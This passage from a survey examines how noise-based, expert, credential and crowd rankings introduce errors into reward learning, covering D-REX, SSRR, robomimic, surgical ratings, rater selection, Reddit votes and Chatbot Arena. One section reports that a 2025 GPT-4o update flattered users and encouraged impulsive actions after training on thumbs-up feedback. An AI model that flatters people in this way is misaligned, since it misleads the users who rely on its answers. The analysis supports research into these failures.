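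Even when a noise ranking is correct, the reward function learned from it may misjudge behavior better than the clone's. In Huo and colleagues' tests on Hopper, the D-REX reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true return on the noisy runs, but −0.91 on new runs from a better agent. The ranking had only compared the clone with worse versions of itself, and the reward function extrapolated in the wrong direction. The policy trained on it still scored 1,541, compared with 973 for the clone, so a reward function can be useful for a while before it becomes misleading.

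### The midpoint problem

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores the distances between them. Take three runs with increasing noise and returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. Hold r₁ and r₃ fixed and ask which r₂ the ranking loss prefers. Only two comparisons involve the middle run:

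L(r₂) = log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

The derivative is zero when r₂ − r₁ = r₃ − r₂, which gives r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. If r₁ is 4 and r₃ is 0, the loss is lowest at r₂ = 2, where it is 0.25. At r₂ = 3.9 it is 0.66, because the model then gives the clean run only a 52 percent chance of beating the middle one. The noise level does not appear in the formula, so a middle run with 1 percent random actions gets the same return as one with 50 percent, although the first is probably almost as good as the clean run.

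The theorem overstates the problem by treating returns as numbers that can be set independently. In practice, a network computes each return by adding up rewards over states. A run with 1 percent noise may pass through nearly the same states as a clean run, and the network would then have to give both similar returns. D-REX also used widely spread noise levels, and for the robots it discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. The underlying point still holds, because the loss contains no information about how much damage each increase in noise did.

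Chen and colleagues measured that damage by adding noise to well-trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable parameters explained an average of 99.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 81.2 percent under D-REX's assumption. The extra parameters make a good fit easier, and a clone of a poor demonstrator may follow a different curve.

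### SSRR: fitting the curve

Their remedy, Self-Supervised Reward Regression or SSRR, replaces comparisons with numerical targets. It first uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to obtain a rough reward function and a policy from the demonstrations. AIRL trains the reward function to tell the demonstrations apart from the policy's own runs, while the policy learns to make them harder to distinguish. SSRR then adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

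σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, c sets the height of the curve, k its slope, and x₀ and y₀ its position. Finally, SSRR fits a new reward function whose total over each run matches the curve at that run's noise level. If 1 percent noise barely lowers the score, a run with that much noise gets nearly the same target as a clean run.

The rough reward may be unreliable on noisy runs, because AIRL trains it mainly on the current policy's behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore also added noise during AIRL training, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL. The table shows the correlation between learned and true reward when each method used runs from Noisy-AIRL or from a behaviour clone.

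| Robot | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL runs | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR, cloned runs | D-REX, cloned runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Hopper | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Ant | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The main comparison is between the first and last columns, which show each method as its designers intended. SSRR is far ahead, but only partly because of the curve. With cloned runs, SSRR did about as badly as D-REX on Hopper and only slightly better on the other two robots. D-REX reached 0.88 on Hopper when it was given Noisy-AIRL runs. Better runs explain most of the improvement on Hopper, while the high correlation on Ant required both the better runs and the curve.

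D-REX's near-zero result on Hopper may also reflect a change to the task. Chen and colleagues switched off the rule that ends a run when Hopper or Ant enters an "unhealthy" state. With that rule on, the return depends almost entirely on how long the run lasts, so even a constant reward for survival would look accurate.

Policies trained with SSRR reached returns of 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944 on the three robots, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For both methods, the team trained the policy on whichever of five reward functions correlated best with the true reward, which a user could not do without access to the true reward.

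### Later methods

Huo and colleagues kept the comparisons but scaled each one by the gap in noise, so that similar noise levels no longer imply a large difference in return. Among the pairs with the most similar noise levels, their reward model ordered 82.0 percent correctly, compared with 76.3 percent for D-REX. The scaling did not solve the extrapolation problem on Hopper, where the correlation on better runs was still −0.62.

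Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, used the difference in noise between two runs to measure how different the runs are. Their network learns the ranking and also learns similar internal representations for runs with similar noise. On HalfCheetah, the resulting policy had a return of 4,956, compared with 1,991 for SSRR and 1,724 for D-REX. Without the distance term, the return was 1,898, so the distances were responsible for most of the gain.

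Li and colleagues assume that the difference in return is proportional to the noise gap, which conflicts with an S-shaped curve. Their proof shows only that the gap limits the size of the difference. They also cite Cui and colleagues (2021), who studied SSRR and found that knowing more noise is worse mattered more than the exact shape of the curve. Information about the size of the noise gap therefore seems to help, but the case for any particular curve is weaker.

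More recent work uses noise differently or avoids it. *SPLASH!* (2025) builds on D-REX for long tasks against an opponent, where people struggle to rank two runs that show different parts of the task. *PROF* (2025) uses noise to choose between reward functions written by a language model. It selects for functions that score both noisy copies of expert runs and runs from an unranked dataset below a threshold based on the expert's returns. It leaves the last step of each noisy copy unchanged, because a random final action could turn a failure into a success or the reverse.

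Pan and colleagues argue that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in complex tasks. They instead infer each demonstrator's skill from the data, and keep updating the scoring model while the new policy trains. Kim and colleagues replace the ranking with a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. This also works for demonstrators who are equally good at different tasks, which a strict ranking cannot represent. But someone has to supply the limits, and a limit that overrates a demonstrator can exclude the true reward.

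### Fewer labels, but systematic errors

Noise-based methods reduce the need for human labels but require extra runs, which are easier to do in a simulator than on a real robot. When Chen and colleagues taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five demonstrations, they had to design smooth disturbances at nine levels because they could not send random speeds to the joints. The trained robot succeeded with 75 percent of its strokes, compared with 20 percent for AIRL alone, and its successful returns were 32 percent faster than the demonstrations.

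Some ranking errors are random. Two runs with similar noise may come out in the wrong order by chance, and more runs or wider gaps between noise levels reduce the effect. The demonstrator's habits cause a systematic error. The driver in the earlier example brakes late on every trip, so ranking the trips cannot show whether late braking is bad. A clone of the driver also brakes late, but random actions sometimes make it brake early. Late braking is therefore more common in the less noisy runs, which rank higher, so the learned reward function may favour it. Generating more runs would only strengthen this false evidence.

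## Ranking by expertise and credentials

The term "expert ranking" covers several methods, and their errors differ. People can rank the demonstrators and give every run the rank of the person who made it. They can ask experts to watch and rate each run. Or they can hire raters with particular credentials to compare runs or other outputs, such as written answers. Ranking by demonstrator gives a person's good and bad runs the same rank. Experts who watch each run can tell them apart, but may misjudge what happened.

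### Ranking people

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) used GPS records from Hangzhou, China, to learn where an empty taxi should look for passengers. They ranked drivers instead of trips, by the share of the day each driver spent without a passenger, and chose ten drivers for each of three ranks: expert, middle and low. They wrote the paper in 2011, and Castro posted it almost unchanged in 2019.

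The demonstrations included weaker drivers because an expert's behaviour may not reveal the whole reward function. Suppose the best driver always takes the ring road. Any reward function that fits this driver must favour the ring road, but it can treat two other routes as equally bad, even if one is a little slower and the other is a dead end. Drivers who took those two routes, with different results, provide the information needed to tell the routes apart.

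The method describes each driver i by a list of numbers, μᵢ, recording how often the driver visits each stretch of road. It then looks for weights w, one per stretch, that give better drivers higher total scores. For each pair of neighbouring ranks, it sets two thresholds, a and b:

w · μᵢ ≤ a + εᵢ for each driver i in the lower rank

w · μⱼ ≥ b − ςⱼ for each driver j in the higher rank

The algorithm makes the gap b − a as wide as it can while keeping the error terms ε and ς small. A large error term means the driver's behaviour does not fit the assigned rank.

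The learned values were high near bus stations and hospitals and low on mountain roads. They were also high at the airport, where even the top drivers spent little time. Castro and colleagues judged this map by whether it looked plausible, which is weak evidence that it would help a driver. They also pooled rush hours with late nights, so a driver with a favourable shift could outrank a more skilful one.

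In work on the related problem of finding good routes, drivers often turned out to be in the wrong rank. Removing the drivers with the largest error terms greatly improved the preliminary results. The improvement could mean that those drivers were misranked, but removing the worst-fitting drivers will make almost any model look more consistent.

### A good operator's bad run

A correct ranking of people can still produce wrong comparisons between runs. Suppose Ana and Ben each use a robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg three times. Ana's runs have true returns of 9, 8 and 3, the last being low because she dropped the nut. Ben's have true returns of 6, 5 and 4. Ana averages 6.7 and Ben 5, so she is the better operator.

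If every run inherits its operator's rank, Ana's runs rank above Ben's in all nine comparisons between them. The three comparisons that involve the dropped nut are wrong, so pairwise accuracy is 67 percent. A reward function fitted to these labels may give some credit for dropping the nut. The ranking doesn't compare Ana's good runs with her bad one, because all three have the same rank. Those comparisons would have been especially useful, since Ana's style is much the same in all three runs.

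Style also causes a systematic error. If Ana always approaches the peg from the left and Ben from the right, the approach from the left ranks higher in all nine comparisons, whether or not the side affects performance.

Castro and colleagues' method avoids some of these errors by averaging each driver's behaviour before comparing drivers. In the example, it would compare Ana's average with Ben's and rank them correctly. But it would have one comparison to learn from instead of nine, and Ana's habits would still count in her favour.

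### The skill labels in robomimic

The best-known skill labels in robot learning come from robomimic, the benchmark behind the CuraEval tests. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six operators control simulated robot arms with smartphones. On most tasks, each operator recorded 50 runs. The team labeled two operators "better" (experienced), two "okay" (adequate) and two "worse" (inexperienced). The labels therefore mix experience with proficiency, and each one applies to all of an operator's runs.

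The labels do contain information, since policies trained on runs from higher-ranked groups succeeded more often. On the square-nut task, behaviour cloning with a memory of recent steps produced policies that succeeded in 66.0 percent of attempts when trained on 100 runs from the better group, 45.3 percent with the okay group and 39.3 percent with the worse group. On the easier can task, the corresponding rates were 99.3, 95.3 and 92.0 percent.

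Individual runs overlap much more than the group names suggest. On the square-nut task, the better operators' runs averaged 185 steps, with a standard deviation of 46, and the worse operators' runs averaged 357 steps, with a standard deviation of 150. If run lengths were normally distributed, a worse operator would finish faster than a better one in about one pair of runs out of seven. This is only a rough estimate of how many comparisons the group labels might get wrong, and a fast run is not always a good one.

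In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the value of the labels by measuring how many runs from the worse operators it took to match a given number from the better ones. With the benchmark's usual limit of 25 seconds per attempt, the square-nut task required 1.55 times as many. When the team gave the same policies 100 seconds, the figure fell to 1.11. Policies trained on the slower operators' runs also took longer to finish, which explained most of the difference on this task. On the can task, the figure fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so slowness explained only part of the difference there.

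A training set with equal numbers of runs from the better and worse operators needed 13 percent more runs than expected from each group's separate value. With 100 runs and a limit of 100 seconds, policies trained on the mixture succeeded in 47 percent of attempts, compared with 52 percent for policies trained only on the worse operators' runs. If the labels measured only quality, replacing half of the worse operators' runs with runs from better operators should not have lowered the success rate.

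With 40 runs, policies trained on just one of the two better operators had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy trained on both. Guo and colleagues found their results consistent with an earlier explanation, that operators who move at different speeds give the policy conflicting examples. A ranking of operators cannot represent such a conflict between two of them.

Runs from low-ranked operators can still be useful. Adding them to an existing set from better operators improved success at all four sizes tested. The study covers only four people and two simulated tasks, so the exact ratios at which worse runs substitute for better ones may not apply elsewhere.

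### Rating each performance: evidence from surgery

Surgical training allows a direct comparison between ranking people and rating their performances. In the JIGSAWS dataset, eight people performed three exercises with a da Vinci surgical robot, up to five times each. Participants with less than 10 hours of practice classed themselves as novices, those with 10 to 100 hours as intermediates, and those with more than 100 as experts. A trained observer also rated each performance on six scales, including respect for tissue and the quality of the final product, for a total of 6 to 30 points.

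Lefor, Harada and colleagues (2020), in *Motion analysis of the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set*, compared the two labels. The table shows the average rating in each group and the rank correlation between self-declared level and rating.

| Exercise | Novices | Intermediates | Experts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | 17.5 | 25.1 | 16.3 | 0.10 |
| Knot-tying | 10.7 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 0.55 |
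| Needle passing | 16.0 | 14.0 | 12.4 | −0.29 |

The labels agreed moderately on knot-tying but hardly at all on suturing, where experts averaged slightly below novices and almost nine points below intermediates. The order was reversed on needle passing, but the correlation was so weak that this could be chance. Ranking by hours would therefore have placed many low-rated suturing runs above high-rated ones.

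It is less clear which label was wrong. The experts finished suturing in 101 seconds on average and the novices in 137, so a ranking by speed would support the hours-based labels. There were also only two experts and two intermediates, so one unusual participant could change the whole pattern, and repeated runs by the same person are not independent evidence.

Researchers nevertheless treat experience as the correct answer when they train software to assess skill. *An Automated Skill Assessment Framework Based on Visual Motion Signals*, for example, uses the self-declared levels as the true labels for JIGSAWS. Most of the 66 studies covered in the review *Machine learning for technical skill assessment in surgery* defined expertise by hours of training or number of cases. The threshold for an expert ranged from 50 cases to 1,000, so a surgeon who counted as an expert in one study could fall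 far short in another.

#### Ratings by trained non-experts

Expert surgeons have little time to watch videos, which has created a market for cheaper ratings. *Evaluating the evaluators* (Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues, 2025) tested C-SATS, a company that trains non-expert medical staff to rate surgery. The company grew out of crowdsourced skill assessment. Forty-eight surgeons, from senior trainees to practising specialists, submitted 70 videos of gallbladder removals and hernia repairs. The raters did not know who was operating.

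Ratings rose with the number of operations a surgeon reported doing, with correlations of 0.65 for gallbladder removal and 0.54 for hernia repair. Experienced surgeons accounted for most of this relationship. Among trainees, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.22, too weak to distinguish from chance in such small groups. Trainees and practising surgeons received almost identical average scores: 20.21 and 20.25 for gallbladder removal, and 20.45 and 20.46 for hernia repair.

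Laverty and colleagues concluded that the ratings could not be used to tell novices from experts. They may be right, but the study's design allows other explanations. Surgeons chose which videos to submit, so weaker surgeons may have left out their worst work. Case counts are also an imperfect measure of expertise, since a surgeon can repeat the same mistakes for years.

#### How far assessors agree

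Agreement among assessors varies with the task. In *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment*, assessors rated experienced surgeons 35 percent higher than novices on videos of rectal surgery, but the assessors' reliability averaged only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Shortening surgical training through robotics*, a trial on human cadavers, two assessors trained in the scoring system reached 0.78 for part of a gallbladder removal and 0.99 for suturing.

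A short calculation converts these figures into pairwise agreement. If the scores follow a bell curve and r is the correlation between two assessors, the chance that they put two randomly chosen performances in the same order is:

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.49 corresponds to two assessors agreeing on the order of 66 percent of pairs, 0.78 to 78 percent, and 0.99 to 95 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. These conversions are approximate because the studies may not have calculated reliability in the same way. Still, assessors can disagree on many pairs even when reliability looks respectable.

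Patient outcomes would be a better test than agreement, and both experience and rated skill seem to predict them to some extent. The review *Advancements and challenges in robotic surgery* reports fewer complications among surgeons with more than twenty robotic procedures than among trainees in their first twenty. Laverty and colleagues cite studies linking rated technique to complications after weight-loss surgery and leaks after pancreatic surgery. But JIGSAWS involved no patients, and Laverty and colleagues left outcomes to future work, so these data cannot show whether hours, case counts or ratings would rank individual operations most accurately.

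### How AI developers choose raters

Developers of language models first selected raters largely by their agreement with researchers. When OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained on human feedback, it used 75 percent agreement with its researchers' labels as a soft cutoff. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's practice in 2022. Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for their agreement on which answers were helpful or harmless, although it removed a few whose work was very poor.

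Screening for agreement removes careless raters, but it also favours people who share the researchers' blind spots. It works badly when the researchers cannot judge the answers, as with advanced chemistry or law. For those subjects, developers look for raters with professional knowledge.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests how well AI models judge answers about images. To build the test, the researchers worked with the annotation company Surge AI to hire specialists in mathematics and in each of 30 college subjects, as well as raters for general questions, at $250 an hour. Three raters judged each long answer by majority vote.

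For the college-subject and mathematics questions, the team gave the specialists answers with correct final results and asked whether the reasoning was also sound. The team discarded about 40 percent of these examples based on the specialists' verdicts. A filter that checked only the final result would have kept all of them.

Expert raters still disagreed. In early trials, all three gave the same verdict on whether an answer was correct only 61 percent of the time. Yasunaga and colleagues then told raters to look for major errors and omissions, and the figure rose to 75 percent. When three yes-or-no verdicts are split, one of the three possible pairs of raters still agrees. The agreement between two raters therefore rose from 74 percent to 83 percent:

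0.61 + 0.39/3 = 0.74

0.75 + 0.25/3 = 0.83

Some of the gain probably came from making the question easier. Raters in the trials had argued over details such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, and the new instructions were to ignore such details. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that a high agreement rate depends on the instructions as well as the raters, and is weak evidence of how often raters would agree on cases the instructions exclude.

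Agreement can also come from shared habits. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tested AI models on whether a news article supported a summary of it. Two of the models agreed with each other in 89 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for human raters. Yet the language models in the test matched only about 70 to 74 percent of the human labels. The agreement rate cannot show whether the models shared mistakes or the human labels contained many errors.

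Gehrmann also argues that existing models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. This is a good reason to pay for expertise, but a degree, like an operator's skill group, describes a person rather than each label or run they produce. If a chemist misreads a question, ranking by credentials still places the wrong label high, just as ranking by skill group placed Ana's run high even though she dropped a nut.

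### Three models of the rater's role

Counting a rater's mistakes requires knowing what the rater was supposed to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Under the extension model, raters apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to examine. Under the evidence model, raters provide information about something independent of the developers, either a fact or the views of a community. Under the authority model, raters have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the wider public.

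Each role implies a different standard for a correct label. Coyne's distinction leads to the following account of errors:

| Role | What the label should match | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developers' own judgment | A choice the developers would reject |
| Evidence about facts | The facts | A false judgment, even if the developers share it |
| Evidence about a community | The spread of views in that community | A biased sample, or a minority view lost in averaging |
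| Authority | The decision of a representative group, within reasonable limits | An unrepresentative group, or developers overruling its decision |

Developers often mix these roles, sometimes in ways that defeat their purpose. If a company wants to learn what the public finds offensive, dismissing raters for disagreeing with its staff removes the information it needs. Coyne finds smaller inconsistencies in real projects. OpenAI mostly treated raters as extensions of its researchers, but it also asked candidates how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which looks more like a search for independent evidence.

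Vague instructions cause a related problem. OpenAI asked raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply company policy, their own views or their community's standards. Coyne plausibly suggests that this guessing may partly explain low agreement among raters, but offers no experiment to test it. Raters can also disagree when their role is fairly clear, as in the garage-floor example.

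#### A disputed comparison

The role a ranker takes can change which answer ranks higher. In a made-up case, a user asks a language model to explain a song lyric that contains a slur. Answers A and B both explain the lyric accurately, but A quotes it in full and B masks the slur with asterisks. The developers prefer B. In a representative panel of 100 people, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B, and most panel members from the group that the slur targets are among the 40.

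Under the extension model, a rater who chose A made an error, and the developers can change the label to B. If raters are there to provide evidence about facts, the comparison was a poor question, because both answers are accurate and no fact makes either one better.

If the aim is to learn the community's views, the rater made no error, and the correct result is the 60–40 split. In the Bradley-Terry model, that split means the two answers' scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A team that combined the votes by recording only the majority's choice would introduce an error, because it would train the reward model as if everyone preferred A and push the difference much higher.

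Under the authority model, majority rule favours A, and the developers would be wrong to overrule that result. But Coyne notes that fairness may justify giving a minority more influence. If the panel's rules gave extra weight to the people the slur targets, B could win with the same votes.

The distinction therefore changes the label but does not settle which role is right. Coyne recommends judging offensiveness by community standards, which would preserve the 60–40 split. A company could reply that masking slurs is part of its house style, which Coyne generally leaves to the developers. Measuring agreement would not resolve the dispute, because a 60–40 split suggests unreliable raters under the extension model but is the correct answer if the aim is to learn what the community thinks.

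## Ranking by crowds: paid raters, votes and user feedback

When a comparison has a right answer, a crowd can be more accurate than its members. This requires each member to be right more often than not, and to make mistakes independently of the others. Suppose that five raters compare the same two answers, each has a 70 percent chance of picking the better one, and the majority decides. The majority is right if three, four or all five raters are right:

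10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The factors 10 and 5 are the number of ways to choose which three and which four of the five raters are right. The crowd ranks 84 percent of pairs correctly.

Now suppose that in one pair out of five, the worse answer has a confident tone that fools every rater. The majority is wrong on all of those pairs and does as well as before on the rest:

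0.8 × 0.837 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.67

Extra raters can push the 0.837 towards 1, but the total can never exceed 0.8.

| Raters | Independent mistakes | One cue fools everyone on a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 56% |
| 5 | 84% | 67% |
| 25 | 98% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

The gap exists partly because the cue makes each rater less accurate. If each rater did better on the other pairs, enough to still be right 70 percent of the time overall, five raters would rank 79 percent of pairs correctly, and adding more raters still couldn't raise that above 80 percent.

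This problem can occur even when agreement is high. The five raters are unanimous on every pair with the misleading cue, but on only 17 percent of the ordinary pairs. If a developer kept only the unanimous labels to get cleaner data, 60 percent of those labels would be wrong.

### Paid raters

Anyone who pays for labels has to choose between labelling more pairs and labelling the same pairs repeatedly. Webis-ArgQuality-20, a dataset of arguments on 20 debate topics, is an example of the first choice. One crowd worker judged each of its 13,952 pairs, according to *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026). The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which Brown and colleagues also used to collect rankings of Atari runs.

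Collecting one label per pair can be sensible because each of the 1,271 arguments appears in about 22 comparisons, so independent errors partly cancel out when a Bradley-Terry model combines them. But with only one label per pair, nobody can measure how often two workers would have agreed. The dataset's makers instead required workers to have an approval rate of at least 95 percent. This is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted, so it doesn't measure the quality of individual labels in the dataset.

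Having only one label per item also makes it harder to test other judges. Ocampo and colleagues compared 12 AI models with the workers, and the best reached a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of the shortfall may come from workers' mistakes, but estimating how much would require repeated labels.

#### Ties and "not sure"

The workers could also declare a tie, which Ocampo and colleagues counted as one win for each side. In the Bradley-Terry model, this pulls the two scores together. If run A's return is 2 higher than run B's, a tie adds about 2.3 to the cross-entropy loss, compared with 1.4 if the returns are equal.

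Without a tie option, undecided raters have to guess. Random guesses largely cancel out, but if undecided raters tend to pick the longer answer, the forced choice creates a systematic error. A "not sure" button can help by separating pairs the rater cannot judge from pairs the rater considers equally good. The developer can then send the pairs marked "not sure" to a specialist.

#### Attention, pay and AI tools

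Inattentive raters do less damage than a cue that misleads many raters in the same way. If a fifth of all labels come from people clicking at random, average accuracy falls from 70 to 66 percent, and a majority vote of five raters ranks 78 percent of pairs correctly instead of 84. Adding raters can make up this loss.

Paying raters per comparison could make this worse because it rewards speed, and the fastest way to choose between two long answers is to judge by something visible at a glance. Hourly pay removes that incentive but does not make hard questions easy. Even the well-paid specialists in Yasunaga and colleagues' study disagreed with one another.

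Raters who ask a chatbot for the verdict are no longer independent. If the chatbot is also right 70 percent of the time and two of the five raters copy it, the majority is right on 78 percent of pairs, the same as with three independent raters. If three copy it, they decide every vote, and the crowd is only as accurate as the chatbot. Asking the same model several times adds little, since the models that Ocampo and colleagues tested changed their label in fewer than 8 percent of cases across three runs. Copying also increases agreement, so a statistical model that weights raters by how much they agree with each other could give the copiers extra weight.

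### Forum votes

Paid raters can work without seeing each other's choices, but forum voters usually see the current score before they vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested whether seeing the score affects votes on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly chose which of 101,281 comments would have their ratings altered, so differences in quality could not explain the results.

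A comment with an artificial up-vote was 32 percent more likely to get an up-vote from its next viewer, and its final rating was 25 percent higher on average. An artificial down-vote attracted further down-votes, but also enough corrective up-votes to cancel them. According to MIT News, the up-vote effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

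Boosted comments rose at least partly because voters changed their opinions. Taylor (2013), one of the three researchers, writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that they found little evidence that these comments had drawn a friendlier group of voters. The same groups of users gave a larger share of up-votes after seeing a raised score.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself and got different results. One random up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11 percent on average but had no significant effect on the average score of comments. One random down-vote lowered the scores of posts by 5 percent and those of comments by 37 percent.

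The sites' designs may explain some of the difference. The site in the earlier experiment sorted comments by time, whereas Reddit sorts them by votes, so a vote on Reddit changes both a comment's visible score and its position. Glenski and Weninger suggest that a single down-vote in a long thread may push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit shows by default, but they did not record positions, so they could not check this. Both experiments support the conclusion that the same comment can end up with a different score because of an early vote, which matters to anyone who uses comment scores as labels.

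#### Timing and visibility

Position matters for whole articles too. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) reports that articles on Hacker News, a technology news site, received 57 more up-votes on average if they first appeared on the front page than if they first appeared elsewhere, after adjusting for the time and day of submission. This comparison was not randomised, but articles entered the ranking with roughly equal scores, so their starting position depended largely on the other articles in the ranking at the time.

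Early comments have a similar advantage. In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) studied more than three million comments in Reddit's mental health communities, using GPT-4 to rate their quality. Comments from the first half-hour after a post had lower ratings than those from the next half-hour, yet earlier comments got more up-votes. To see how much of this was due to earlier comments being available for longer, the team simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments already there. Early comments also got more votes in the simulation, but their lead was smaller than on Reddit.

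Reddit's sorting rules probably widened the gap. When two comments have equal scores, Reddit puts the older one on top, where more people see it. In Reddit's ranking, the top tenth of comments had lower quality than the next tenth, but when Ye and colleagues broke ties at random, the top tenth had higher quality. An AI model's rating is an imperfect measure of quality, especially for emotional support, but it is unlikely to depend on how Reddit breaks ties.

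### How SHP turns votes into comparisons

Developers use Reddit votes to choose web pages for training data and to make comparisons for reward models. The best-known set of such comparisons is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 question-and-answer communities, on subjects from baking to law. A comment's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes, plus one.

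The researchers used timestamps to correct for early comments' head start. Suppose one comment appears at 9:00 and ends with 40 points, and another appears at noon and ends with 60. The later comment scored higher despite having less time, so SHP records it as better. If the later comment had ended with 30 points, SHP would have left the pair out, because the older one might have scored higher only because it was visible for longer.

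This removes the most obvious timing error but adds a subtler one. Every winner in SHP is the later comment, so anything more common in later comments is also more common among winners, even if voters do not care about it. Ye and colleagues found that empathy and personal experience became slightly more common over time. If the same happens in SHP's communities, a reward model could learn to favour these features only because of how the researchers selected the pairs.

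The researchers acknowledge that herding also remains, so the labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted without seeing the scores. They also warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. The labels contain random error too, because a comment with 3 points can beat one with 2, so a single vote can decide the label. The researchers suggest training only on pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score.

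#### The May 2026 noise audit

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports its highest noise estimate for SHP and one of its lowest for HelpSteer, in which paid annotators rated answers on several scales.

| Dataset | Kind of label | Flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ratings by people and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Ratings by people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings by AI | 6.1% |
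| HH-RLHF | Comparisons by people | 39.0% |
| SHP | Comparisons from votes | 47.8% |

The team found these errors with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a statistical model assigns a low probability. Nobody reread the answers to find the errors, so "noise" here means disagreement with a model's prediction.

Such disagreement may arise because the voters made a mistake, the model missed something, or the two comments are about equally good. In Coyne's terms, a label can also correctly show what a forum likes and still be wrong about the facts.

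SHP's rate of random error must be below 48 percent. At that rate, even a perfect judge of comments would match only 52 percent of the labels, but the Stanford researchers' models matched 72 to 73 percent of labels not used in training. By this reasoning, random errors affect at most about 28 percent of the labels, at least among the comparisons short enough for the models to process.

Systematic errors could raise the total, but Cleanlab is likely to miss them because a model can learn to predict them. If every annotator prefers long answers, for example, a model trained on their labels will predict that long answers win, so Cleanlab is unlikely to flag those labels as errors. HelpSteer's low figure therefore shows that its labels are predictable, but not necessarily that they are correct.

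The type of label may explain much of the gap between the two datasets. The three datasets with low figures have ratings, while the two with high figures have comparisons. The audit's method scores one answer at a time, and its implementation notes do not describe how the team handled SHP's pairs. If they labelled every winner "good" and every loser "bad", a comment with 40 points would be labelled good when paired with one that had 10 and bad when paired with one that had 60. A model given only that comment could not predict both labels, even though both comparisons might be right.

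### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Chatbot users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings cost little to collect and come from real use, but users choose when to rate and may reward an answer for agreeing with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

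OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It noted that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

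This is good evidence that feedback contributed, but not that it was the only cause. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgment. It gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. The results were favourable, as expected if the model had learned to give answers that users liked at the time. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when user tests look good.

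### Voting on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards collect comparisons on a large scale. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. Voters do not see earlier votes, which prevents the herding that occurs on forums, but they can still have the same preferences and change their standards.

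Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked voters' standards using 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The increase also appeared among returning voters, identified by network address, and persisted after controls for prompt type. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat.

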